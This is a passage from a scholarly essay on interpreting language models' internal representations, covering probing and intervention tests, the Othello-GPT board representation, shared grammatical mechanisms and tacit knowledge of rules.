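so that each probe's answer ends up closer to q. The intervention must also leave other properties alone, as her control condition requires. A correct intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the true answer. An activation misrepresents a property if correcting it in this way improves the model's output.

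For example, a probe might give "noun" a probability of 0.2 for "waltzes". The correct distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence is −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits. An intervention that raises the probe's probability to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, and the intervention leaves other information, such as the sentence's structure, unchanged, the original activation misrepresented the word.

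Replacing the activation with one from another sentence is not a correction in this sense. It shows what would have happened if the activation had been as it was in the other sentence, whereas the explanation of BERT's error concerns what would have happened if it had represented "waltzes" correctly. Harding suggests using a probe's gradient to adjust the original activation, while also minimising changes to the answers of other probes:

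loss = CE(true answer, g_Z(h′)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

CE is cross-entropy and h′ is the adjusted activation. The first term moves the probe's prediction for property Z towards the true value. The other terms keep the probes for every other property Y close to their original predictions, and the weights λ_Y set how much each property counts.

Some earlier experiments come close to this test. When Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues adjusted an LSTM's information about grammatical number towards the correct verb, the network made fewer mistakes. They used one probe at a time and did not add terms to protect other properties, so their experiment only approximates the test, but the improvement is what we would expect if the network had often misrepresented number.

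Harding's definition of misrepresentation is too broad. Suppose a probe already gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for "The man with the children", but "children" causes an error in a later layer, and the model gives "wave" a higher probability than "waves". Changing the activation to raise the probe's probability to 0.99 might be enough to restore "waves". The definition would then count the activation as misrepresenting the number, even though the activation was right and the error occurred later. Harding treats representation as a matter of degree and might call this a very slight misrepresentation. A more informative definition would also require that the probes give the wrong number the higher probability before the correction, which would distinguish an error in the activation from an error in how the model uses it.

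Truth directions have yet to do well on a test of this kind. In Ying and colleagues' steering experiment, the domain-specific directions had their largest effect, about 0.10, where the model was already most confident of the right answer, and almost none where it favoured the wrong one. Successful corrections should show the opposite pattern. But the experiment was not designed to find misrepresentations, because it added the same vector for every question without first checking whether the model had represented a false answer as true.

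### Familiar names and invented answers

A more promising candidate is a state that seems to mean "I know about this". In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and co-authors used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that are active on names of people, films and places the model can recall facts about, and other features that are active on names it doesn't recognise. When they increased the "known" features on questions about unfamiliar names, the model became more likely to invent an answer. Increasing the "unknown" features made it decline to answer, even about famous people.

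Anthropic's study found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features make the model decline to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers correctly when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The arrangement can go wrong without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. According to the researchers, the model recognised his name, which suppressed its tendency to decline even though it could not recall a paper of his.

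These features meet Harding's first two criteria. They carry information about whether the model knows the name, and the model uses that information to decide whether to answer. Making the model treat an unfamiliar name as known is a modify intervention that makes the features wrong about that name. The model then invents answers, which shows what would happen if the features were wrong. Misrepresentation is therefore possible in principle, which is all her third criterion requires.

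Showing that a naturally occurring mistake is a misrepresentation takes more evidence. The researcher has to start with a question that the model got wrong without intervention, reduce the "known" state, and find that the output improves. She also has to check that the model still has its other information about the person, since it might otherwise decline to answer only because it can no longer identify the person. Her performance measure must also rate "I don't know" above a wrong answer, or replacing one with the other could not count as an improvement. Steering that makes a model decline more often, including on questions it can answer correctly, is not enough evidence.

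The state might also mean "this name is familiar" instead of "I know the answer". In that case it was accurate about Karpathy, and the error arose in the later layers, which produced an answer as if familiarity were knowledge. The two meanings predict different activity when the name is familiar but the requested fact is obscure, and when the name is unfamiliar but the prompt contains the answer. If the state is active in the first case and inactive in the second, "familiar name" is the better label. The explanation of invented answers might then be right about the mechanism but wrong in describing the state as a false belief about what the model knows.

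### When no label fits

All these tests require a list of candidate contents. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that the right content may be missing from every such list because people have no concept for it. They call a state with such content a xeno-representation. It would be stable and affect the model's behaviour, and researchers could locate, measure and manipulate it without being able to say what it stands for.

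Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. There are only countably many finite descriptions, but an idealised activation space with real-number coordinates has uncountably many possible properties, so most of them have no finite description. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on a computer, because the computer stores each number with limited precision. The model therefore has a finite number of possible activations, and in principle one could define any property of them with an enormous list. Anything the model computes also has a finite description in its code and weights. The more serious point is that such a description might not correspond to any concept a person could grasp. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use distinctions of this kind is an empirical question.

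Current methods would tend to miss states that match no concept researchers thought to test. A probe needs labels, which people supply. Researchers who search for truth, refusal or grammatical number will find states that match those concepts well or badly, but will learn little about other states.

The lack of a good label is weak evidence that none exists. The researcher may have overlooked an ordinary concept, as happened with a board-game model whose representation of the squares fitted "mine and yours" better than "black and white". Or the direction may mix several familiar concepts, as Ying and colleagues suspect of their general truth direction. The case for a xeno-representation would be stronger if a state had the same effects across many inputs, could not be divided into parts with simpler meanings, and every label proposed by people or other models failed when tested on new inputs.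 Until then, a researcher can report where the state is, which inputs activate it and what changing it does, and leave its meaning unspecified.

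## A complete case: the board state in Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, they claim that it represents the board. Several groups have since retested this claim with different methods, so it can serve as a worked example of the steps described so far.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8 × 8 board. Black and white take turns adding a disc. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

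The model receives none of these rules. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and a game is a list of squares with no record of colours, flips or missed turns. Li and colleagues trained one model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Each model has 8 layers, and each activation is a list of 512 numbers. In new games, the first model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model. Memorising games can't explain these low error rates, because when Li and colleagues removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02% on games the model had never seen.

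In the five-part form, their claim is roughly this:

> The activations in layers 4 to 8, at the token for the last move, represent whether each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white. The computation that follows uses these activations to rank legal next moves above illegal ones in games made of random legal moves.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the state of each square. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

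| Probe | Untrained model (%) | Championship games (%) | Random games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| One hidden layer | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

Training the model barely improved the linear probes' scores, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that even these modest scores are weak evidence that the model represents the board. Garg gave classifiers a summary of the moves that recorded which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not which discs were flipped. The best classifier labelled about 80% of the squares correctly, matching the best linear probe. The non-linear probe did far better, with an error rate of 1.7%.

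But Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the non-linear probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves. Jin and Rinard faced the same problem with their robot. The poor scores on the untrained model are only weak evidence against this, because that model's activations may hold the moves in a form that is harder to read.

Editing the model's representation of the board is a better test. If square E6 was white, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation at the last move's position by gradient descent until the probe classified E6 as black, then ran the next layer. That layer tended to change E6 back to white, presumably using information from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit at every layer from 4 to 8. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among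 the model's eight most probable moves, plus the legal moves missing from those eight.

Over 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the average error count was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Each illegal move in the list also displaces a legal one, which counts as two errors, so 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

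The study's most impressive result comes from the unreachable boards, which can't have appeared in the model's training data. Given an activation representing one of these boards, the later layers produced the moves that the rules of Othello allow on it. Activations that no text produces are usually a reason for suspicion because they may trigger a dormant pathway, but such a pathway would be very unlikely to produce the right list of moves a thousand times.

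### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents the board linearly. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was non-linear because they labelled discs "black" or "white", and with those labels a linear probe never classified more than 75% of squares correctly. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe on the same model classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer.

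A simplified example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 when a square's disc is mine and −1 when it is yours. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "black" must give the coordinate a single weight, and any weight that helps on black's turns hurts equally on white's. A probe with a hidden layer can combine the coordinate with whose turn it is, which is probably how Li and colleagues' probes succeeded.

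Nanda and colleagues' baseline is weak, because their linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty". Garg's comparison is more useful. A summary of the moves that leaves out flips predicts 81% of the squares under the new labels, and a linear probe closes 92% of the gap between that score and 100%. The activations therefore carry the effects of the flips in a form that a single layer could extract.

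This also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer, instead of running gradient descent through a probe.

| Edit | Errors with no edit | Gradient edit | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Some part of the network has to combine the edited square with the rest of the board, because the moves that become legal when the disc on E6 is flipped depend on the discs around it. A direct effect on the output, which is possible because the edits reach the last layers, would not be enough to explain these changes. A fixed vector pushes the scores of the 60 moves in much the same way every time, whatever the surrounding discs are.

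The activations still carry the content first attributed to them, whether each disc is black or white, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into a colour. The edits by Li and colleagues could not distinguish the two descriptions, since on any given turn making a disc black and changing its owner are the same edit. Two later findings favour the relative description. One "mine" direction per square works for both players, whereas a "black" direction would have to reverse on every turn. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting our preconceptions onto a model. They add that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer, but here the layers that use the board state give a reason to prefer the relative label.

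The label "mine" might also need refining, because Nanda and colleagues apply it to black's discs on odd-numbered moves and white's on even-numbered ones, which is wrong after a missed turn. Garg found that the model's top choice is legal 98.67% of the time after a missed turn, compared with 99.94% overall, so the model usually seems to identify whose turn it is. Probing and editing the board state only in positions after a missed turn would show whether it depends on the player or the move number.

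### Many small rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that the model cannot update the board after each move, as a person would, because that takes up to 60 consecutive steps and the model has only eight layers. A 2024 analysis of its neurons suggests that it instead applies many local rules at once. Under one rule, if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the codes for B4, C4 and D4 shift towards "yours". The rule misfires when B4 or C4 already belongs to the current player, but later layers usually correct the mistake. The analysis could not rule out a more compact algorithm, but it found none.

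A representation that the model builds from rough, local rules still represents the board, and the edits show that the model relies on it. The local rules do undermine the more ambitious claim that the model has learned the rules of Othello in the general form a person would state.

They also make it less surprising that the model has other ways of choosing a move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by comparing the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right with the earliest at which the predicted moves were right. From about move 30, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. By then most squares are full and an empty one is more likely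 to be legal, so a shortcut might be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board after move 30 still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The represented board therefore affects the choice of move throughout the game, but late in the game other things may affect it too.

### Does the model treat the same board as the same?

The edits were scored only on the next move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading that measure can be. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, and keeps no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

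They propose two tests that look further ahead in the game. In both, the model accepts a continuation if it gives each move in it more than some small probability. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The same continuations are legal after both lists, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same ones after both. The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different boards and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the shortest continuations the model accepts only after the first list that are in fact legal only after the first.

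Vafa and colleagues report that models of Othello, logic puzzles and taxi routes in Manhattan did well on the usual tests, but that their own new tests showed the models' world models to be far less coherent than they appear. According to Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, the Othello model that fails is the one trained on championship games. It accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the resulting games invalid. The model trained on random games does not fail in this way.

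The comparison does not separate the effect of the kind of game from that of the number of games, since Li and colleagues' random training set was nearly 180 times larger than their championship set. The distinction test is also slightly biased against a model of expert play, which should give a legal but terrible move almost no probability. The compression test is less biased, because a bad move is equally bad however the players reached that position.

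A related doubt about the model trained on random games is that its state might partly mean "these are the legal moves now" instead of recording the whole board. The two meanings differ for boards that have different discs but the same legal next moves, and *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence that Othello-GPT is particularly fragile on such boards. The paper attributes the model's tendency to group these boards together to the part of the training signal that comes from the next move. It also argues that the model represents squares with no bearing on the next move because doing so helps predict later moves or because those squares share circuits with squares that do matter.

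Probes recover the contents of nearly all the squares, so the model's internal state carries more than a list of legal moves. It is less clear whether the model uses the squares that don't affect the next move. A researcher could test this by editing one of them, keeping the edit in place, and checking whether the model's predictions change two or three moves later as the rules require.

### Other networks and natural mistakes

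In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report that the models learned very similar board features, with up to 99% accuracy in matching features to the board without labels. They conclude that the models internalise the rules of the game instead of memorising patterns. The agreement between architectures makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network. But all the models learned from the same kind of data, which may be enough to make their features similar, and similarity doesn't show that a model uses a feature.

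*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games with the same board and move names but different rules for which moves are legal or how a move changes the discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards, which would help to distinguish a representation of the board from a record of the moves.

None of this explains why the model sometimes predicts illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes also become less accurate near the end. The model may predict illegal moves because it represents the board incorrectly, but the late shortcuts could equally be the cause. To find out, someone would have to collect illegal predictions, correct the squares that the model represents incorrectly, and check whether the predictions become legal.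 Cao and colleagues can detect illegal moves from the activations, but they leave causal tests to future work.

The verdicts below are for the model trained on random games, with "mine" and "yours" as the content.

| Criterion | Verdict | Deciding result |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry the information | Met | A linear probe is right on about 99% of squares, compared with 81% for a summary of the moves without flips |
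| The model uses it | Met for the next move | Changing a disc's owner cuts errors from 2.72 to 0.10 |
| The test did not produce the result | Largely met | Fixed vectors work, and edits succeed on unreachable boards |
| "Mine" fits better than "black" | Met | One direction per square serves both players |
| The content is the whole board, not just the legal moves | Partly met | Probes recover idle squares, but the edits were scored only on the next move |
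| The state can be wrong | Met | After an edit, the model plays by a board that differs from the real one |
| Natural errors come from a wrong board | Untested | Nobody has corrected the board behind an illegal prediction |
| The model finds the board, then the moves | Partly met | Late in the game, the right moves often appear first |

### What Othello cannot show about language

Othello-GPT shows that training a network to predict the next token can lead it to represent and use something the tokens never describe. It is much weaker evidence that a model trained on English represents and uses any given content.

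Random Othello is unusually favourable to the hypothesis. The board alone determines which moves can come next, so a model that tracks it can predict as well as possible. In ordinary text, a model can predict a lot from word associations, genre and set phrases without working out the situation described. Even in Othello, the result can be much weaker with different data. The championship model had a probe error of 9.4% and had trouble recognising the same board.

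Othello is also unusually easy to test. A short program can compute the correct board after any list of moves, and the rules determine exactly which moves the model should predict after an edit to its board representation. Grammatical number is nearly as easy to test, but no program can list everything a story implies about its characters, or every sentence that should become more likely after an edit to a model's representation of one of them.

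Othello is also a closed world, in which the moves and rules determine everything a model could represent about the board. Words refer to people and places that the text doesn't determine, and editing how Othello-GPT represents discs can't test whether a language model's states refer to them. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the edits are evidence of a board representation that plays a role in prediction, but denies that calling it a world model is enough to establish understanding in any wider sense.

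Li and colleagues suggest two intermediate steps. One is to look for the board state in language models whose training text happened to include game transcripts. The other is to generate simple English from an artificial world whose state the researcher always knows. This would provide exact labels, as Othello does, with text closer to natural language.

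## From one representation to linguistic competence

Even if the claim about layer 10 passed every test, it would explain only how pythia-1b chooses between "waves" and "wave" in sentences with one prepositional phrase. People who know English can produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Noam Chomsky thought they could do this only by applying unconscious rules to hierarchical structures, as Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*.

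A claim about competence therefore needs several further kinds of evidence. The model should use the same state across many constructions. English has one rule of agreement for "The man with the children waves", "The man who the children like waves" and "Behind the children the man waves", and a model with an unrelated mechanism for each has not learned that single rule. The state should also combine with others. After "The boys who the man likes", a model has to track both that the subject "boys" is plural and that "likes" already has its object, and a researcher should be able to change either state without disturbing the other. The mechanism should work for new words, such as an invented noun, and for types of sentence that researchers did not use to find it. Finally, the known mechanisms should account for most of what the model does, because one that is responsible for a tenth of its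 verb choices reveals little about the rest.

### One rule or four thousand entries

Imagine a small language with 50 nouns, each with a singular and a plural form, and 40 verbs. One model stores a separate entry for each of the 4,000 combinations of noun form and verb. Another looks up whether the noun is singular or plural, records the answer in a single state, and uses that state to choose the form of whichever verb follows. It needs only 100 entries for noun forms and 40 for verbs. The two models give the same output for every combination, so no behavioural test in this language can distinguish them.

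An intervention can distinguish the two models. Altering one entry in the first changes one verb after one noun, while setting the state to "plural" in the second changes all 40 verbs after every singular noun. The models would also differ in how they learn a new verb. Once the second has learned the verb's two forms, it can use them with all 100 noun forms, while the first needs 100 new entries.

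In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described the second kind of arrangement as tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding applies his account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025). Tacit knowledge is weaker than explicit knowledge, which a program has if it looks rules up in a database. It is stronger than conformity, which requires only that the behaviour fit the rule. Conformity is too easy to achieve because the same behaviour can fit several rules. If every cat in a set of pictures has both pointed ears and slit pupils, a program that recognises the cats conforms to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. W. V. Quine raised a similar problem for Chomsky in 1970. If speakers can't state their rules, and several sets of rules describe what they say equally well, it is unclear what would make one set the one that guides them.

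Davies's answer is that the rules must match the causal structure inside the system. He sets three conditions:

- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a single mechanism, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", is responsible for all of them.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that belong together share some property that engages this mechanism. (Despite the name, this has nothing to do with grammar.)

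Budding illustrates the conditions with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. The network tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if one mechanism produces "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and all similar openings. A network that has memorised the completion of each opening separately does not have this knowledge, even if it never makes a mistake.

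Many possibilities lie between a full list and a single rule. A model might have one number state for sentences with prepositional phrases and another for sentences with relative clauses. On Davies's account, it would tacitly know two narrow rules, and changing one state would not affect how it handles the other kind of sentence. Experimenters can therefore test how general a model's knowledge is by seeing how many kinds of sentence a single intervention affects.

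### Can a neural network meet the conditions?

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not have a common factor, meaning a single process that handles every input about the same thing. A network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no property that all inputs about coffee share. Without a shared property, different processes might handle different inputs.

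Budding replies that the third condition is stricter than necessary. Language models give inputs with similar meanings similar activations, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the model to process them in the same way. The reply is incomplete because inputs can be similar in some respects and different in others. "Man" and "men" are very close in meaning, but grammatical agreement requires the model to treat them differently.

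The experiments on grammatical number suggest a better answer to Davies. Davies was right that the whole pattern varies with context, but the patterns can still have something in common. Two activations can differ in nearly all of their 2,048 components and still have the same value along one direction. Schiffman's axis for grammatical number is such a direction, although he found it late in each model and not near the input.

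Budding's main evidence that language models meet the second condition concerns facts rather than grammar. In 2022 Meng and co-authors edited the weights of GPT-J, an early language model, to replace single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as expected if a common factor were responsible for each fact. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or changed other facts, and in 2023 Hase and co-authors found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the fact was supposedly stored. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of the common factor's location. Such edits may also activate a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues suggest, which is another reason for caution.

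Budding also notes that some philosophers would not call any of this knowledge, because a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it. An experiment can look for the common factor whether or not it counts as knowledge.

### Do questions and relative clauses share a mechanism?

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) is the most direct search for a common factor in grammar. It tests whether models process seven filler-gap constructions in the same way. In a filler-gap sentence such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", "the gazelle" is the object of "ate" but appears much earlier. Linguists call "the gazelle" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap.

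| Construction | Opening with a filler | Expected next | Opening without one | Expected next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | . | I know that the man liked | him |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | . | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | ? | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
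| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | . | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | . | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search, limited to a single direction. For example, the base might be "I know that the man liked" and the source "I know who the man liked". If the direction carries the information that a filler still needs a gap, replacing the base's value along it with the source's should make a full stop more likely and "him" less likely. To test whether constructions share the direction, they learned it from six constructions and applied it to the seventh. They scored each swap by how far it favoured the source's continuation over the base's, and compared this with the effect on the constructions used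 in training.

They also applied the directions to two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which links words about as far apart but involves no gap. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, such as "liked" and "ran", so the expected continuations were again "him" and a full stop. A direction that encoded only "a full stop comes next" should also work on this second control.

In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, swaps had a significantly larger effect on the held-out construction than on either control. This was true at every position in sentences with one clause and nearly every position in sentences with two. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. These results are good evidence that the models don't use seven separate mechanisms.

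But the mechanism is slightly less general than the rule a linguist would write. Swaps worked better when the fillers in the two sentences were both animate ("who") or both inanimate ("what"), although animacy makes no difference to the structure. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when the words are also repeated.

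Transfer between constructions was also uneven. Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from each construction alone and tested it on the others. Some constructions were good sources, whose directions worked on many others, and some were good sinks, which responded to directions from many others. Constructions that were rarer in a corpus of English tended to be better sinks and, less clearly, more common ones tended to be better sources. The researchers infer that common constructions occur often enough for a model to develop robust mechanisms, which it then reuses for similar, rarer ones. *Filling in the Mechanisms*, a 2026 study of how models learn these constructions, also describes the earlier results as evidence of a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

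The evidence about frequency is weak because it covers only seven constructions, and two of them don't fit the trend. Topicalisation is rare but a poor sink, and relative clauses are the most common but a poor source. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions resemble the others. Their regressions do show more transfer between similar constructions, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. A better test would be to train models on text altered to change how often each construction occurs.

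Boguraev and colleagues also applied directions learned from one-clause sentences to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The swaps worked well up to the first verb, where their effect dropped, and then gradually recovered towards the second. The early success is weak evidence of transfer, because the two kinds of sentence look the same until the first verb. They conclude that transfer across clauses was not strong. This counts against a fully general mechanism, because a filler can be far from its gap, which is partly why linguists became interested in filler-gap sentences.

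It is harder to say whether such a mechanism is general enough to count as a rule. Boguraev and colleagues point out that human grammar has exceptions and people make errors, so imperfect transfer may not distinguish models from people.

### Using grammar and reporting it

The largest models studied this way are Anthropic's. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues experimented on several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in a layer's activations that, averaged over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token then or later. They use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can describe.

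To replace one concept with another, they measure the activation's coordinates c along the two words' directions and exchange them:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, and σ swaps the two coordinates. The rest of the activation stays the same.

In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and then a question about it, and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the question's tokens. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages. The researchers made no replacement at the passage's tokens, so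 the model may have continued in Spanish by using the Spanish words directly.

The model also seems to use grammatical information without representing it in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed it a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, it gave an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear among the lens's top words. When they asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. They found the same for the past tense. The model resembles a speaker who follows a rule without being able to state it, although the model can state it when asked.

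A model's ability to state a rule is weak evidence about how it applies the rule. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that in earlier work by the same group, a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

### Grammar and thinking about the world

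Cognitive scientists call command of a language's rules formal linguistic competence, and the ability to use language to reason and act in the world functional competence. Choosing "waves" takes formal competence, while working out how many men are waving, and whether they might want a reply, takes functional competence. A model could have much of one and little of the other, so evidence for a number state is not evidence that the model understands the scene. A researcher could test for a connection by changing the number state at layer 10 and asking the model how many men there are.

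Gurnee and colleagues report some evidence that linguistic competence and multi-step reasoning depend on different parts of a model's activations. At each position, across a range of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens directions. Sonnet 4.5 still judged whether sentences were acceptable, classified sentiment and found answers in a text about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero when they removed these components over the widest range of layers. Anthropic accordingly lists correct grammar among the things that do not involve the J-space.

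This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. To avoid blocking the model's output, Gurnee and colleagues kept the directions for the ten most likely next words. In a test of agreement, "waves" and "wave" would probably both be among those ten, so neither direction would be removed. The experiment also did not neatly separate language from thought, because removing the J-space made the model much worse at translation and at writing sonnets, which require it to work out what to say as well as use correct grammar.

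The results are more informative about functional competence. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider, and swapping its representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the swap did not work only because the direction for "spider" already contained something of "8".

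The model can also use a single concept for several purposes, as a common factor should allow. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. But the lens cannot show how concepts combine, which we would have to explain to support a claim about competence. For example, it may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which belongs with which.

### How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover?

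A common way to measure the completeness of an explanation is to switch off every part of the model except the proposed mechanism C and see how much of the behaviour remains:

share recovered = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure such as the preference for "waves" over "wave", M is the intact model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. In an invented example, the preference is 3 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 2.4 with only the mechanism working. The mechanism then recovers 80% of the intact model's preference.

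A mechanism that reproduces 80% of the preference may still leave more than 20% to explain, because it can be sufficient for most of the preference without being necessary for it. A stricter test is to remove the same component from both the mechanism and the whole model. If removing one attention head lowers the preference from 2.4 to 0.9 in the mechanism but only from 3 to 2.7 in the whole model, the model has a backup that the explanation doesn't include.

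The share recovered can also exceed 100%. GPT-2 Small did better with only Schiffman's number axis than it did intact, and if guessing is the baseline, the axis recovers 120% of the model's agreement performance. The axis explains how the model gets agreement right but leaves out whatever causes its errors. That may be acceptable in an account of competence, but a complete account of behaviour has to include the errors.

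These measures apply to a chosen set of sentences, and the choice can matter more than the score. If a mechanism recovers 80% of the preference in sentences with a prepositional phrase, and these make up 5% of the sentences in which the model chooses a verb form, the result covers 4% of agreement. Weighting sentences by how common they are could give a high score to an account of a crude shortcut, because the shortcut works when subjects stand right next to their verbs, as they often do. That account could still miss the sentences that require a rule. Reporting each construction separately is better.

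A researcher also cannot judge how complete an explanation is by how much of the activation it covers. In another test, on 90 questions with an unstated step, Gurnee and colleagues split each intermediate concept's representation into two parts. The part inside the J-space made up about 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping that part alone produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% when they swapped the other part.

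By any of these measures, current results fall well short of explaining a model's command of language. Boguraev and colleagues used sentences built from templates, because their method needs closely matched pairs, and they do not estimate how much of ordinary English the shared mechanism explains. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 53%. Swaps of number words worked especially poorly, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them. The failures could therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the tool is inadequate. In its 2025 study, Anthropic likewise found no satisfying explanation for most of the prompts it tried.

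Researchers could use existing methods to make a reasonably complete case for agreement alone. They would list the constructions in which English verbs agree with their subjects, including those with several clauses. For each, they would report how much of the preference the number mechanism recovers, how much remains without it, and whether both figures hold for new nouns. They would also have to show that changing the number state leaves the filler-gap mechanism working, and the reverse.

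## What a finished case shows on each view of understanding

Suppose researchers have finished the case for two of a language model's representations. One is the number state, which now covers every English construction in which a verb agrees with its subject. The other represents the scene a sentence describes, so "The man with the children waves at us" produces a state that represents one man waving. The model uses both states, they work for new words, controls have ruled out artefacts, and every rival meaning has failed its tests. Nobody has a case this complete, and even with one, whether the model understands English would depend on what understanding is.

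### Internalism

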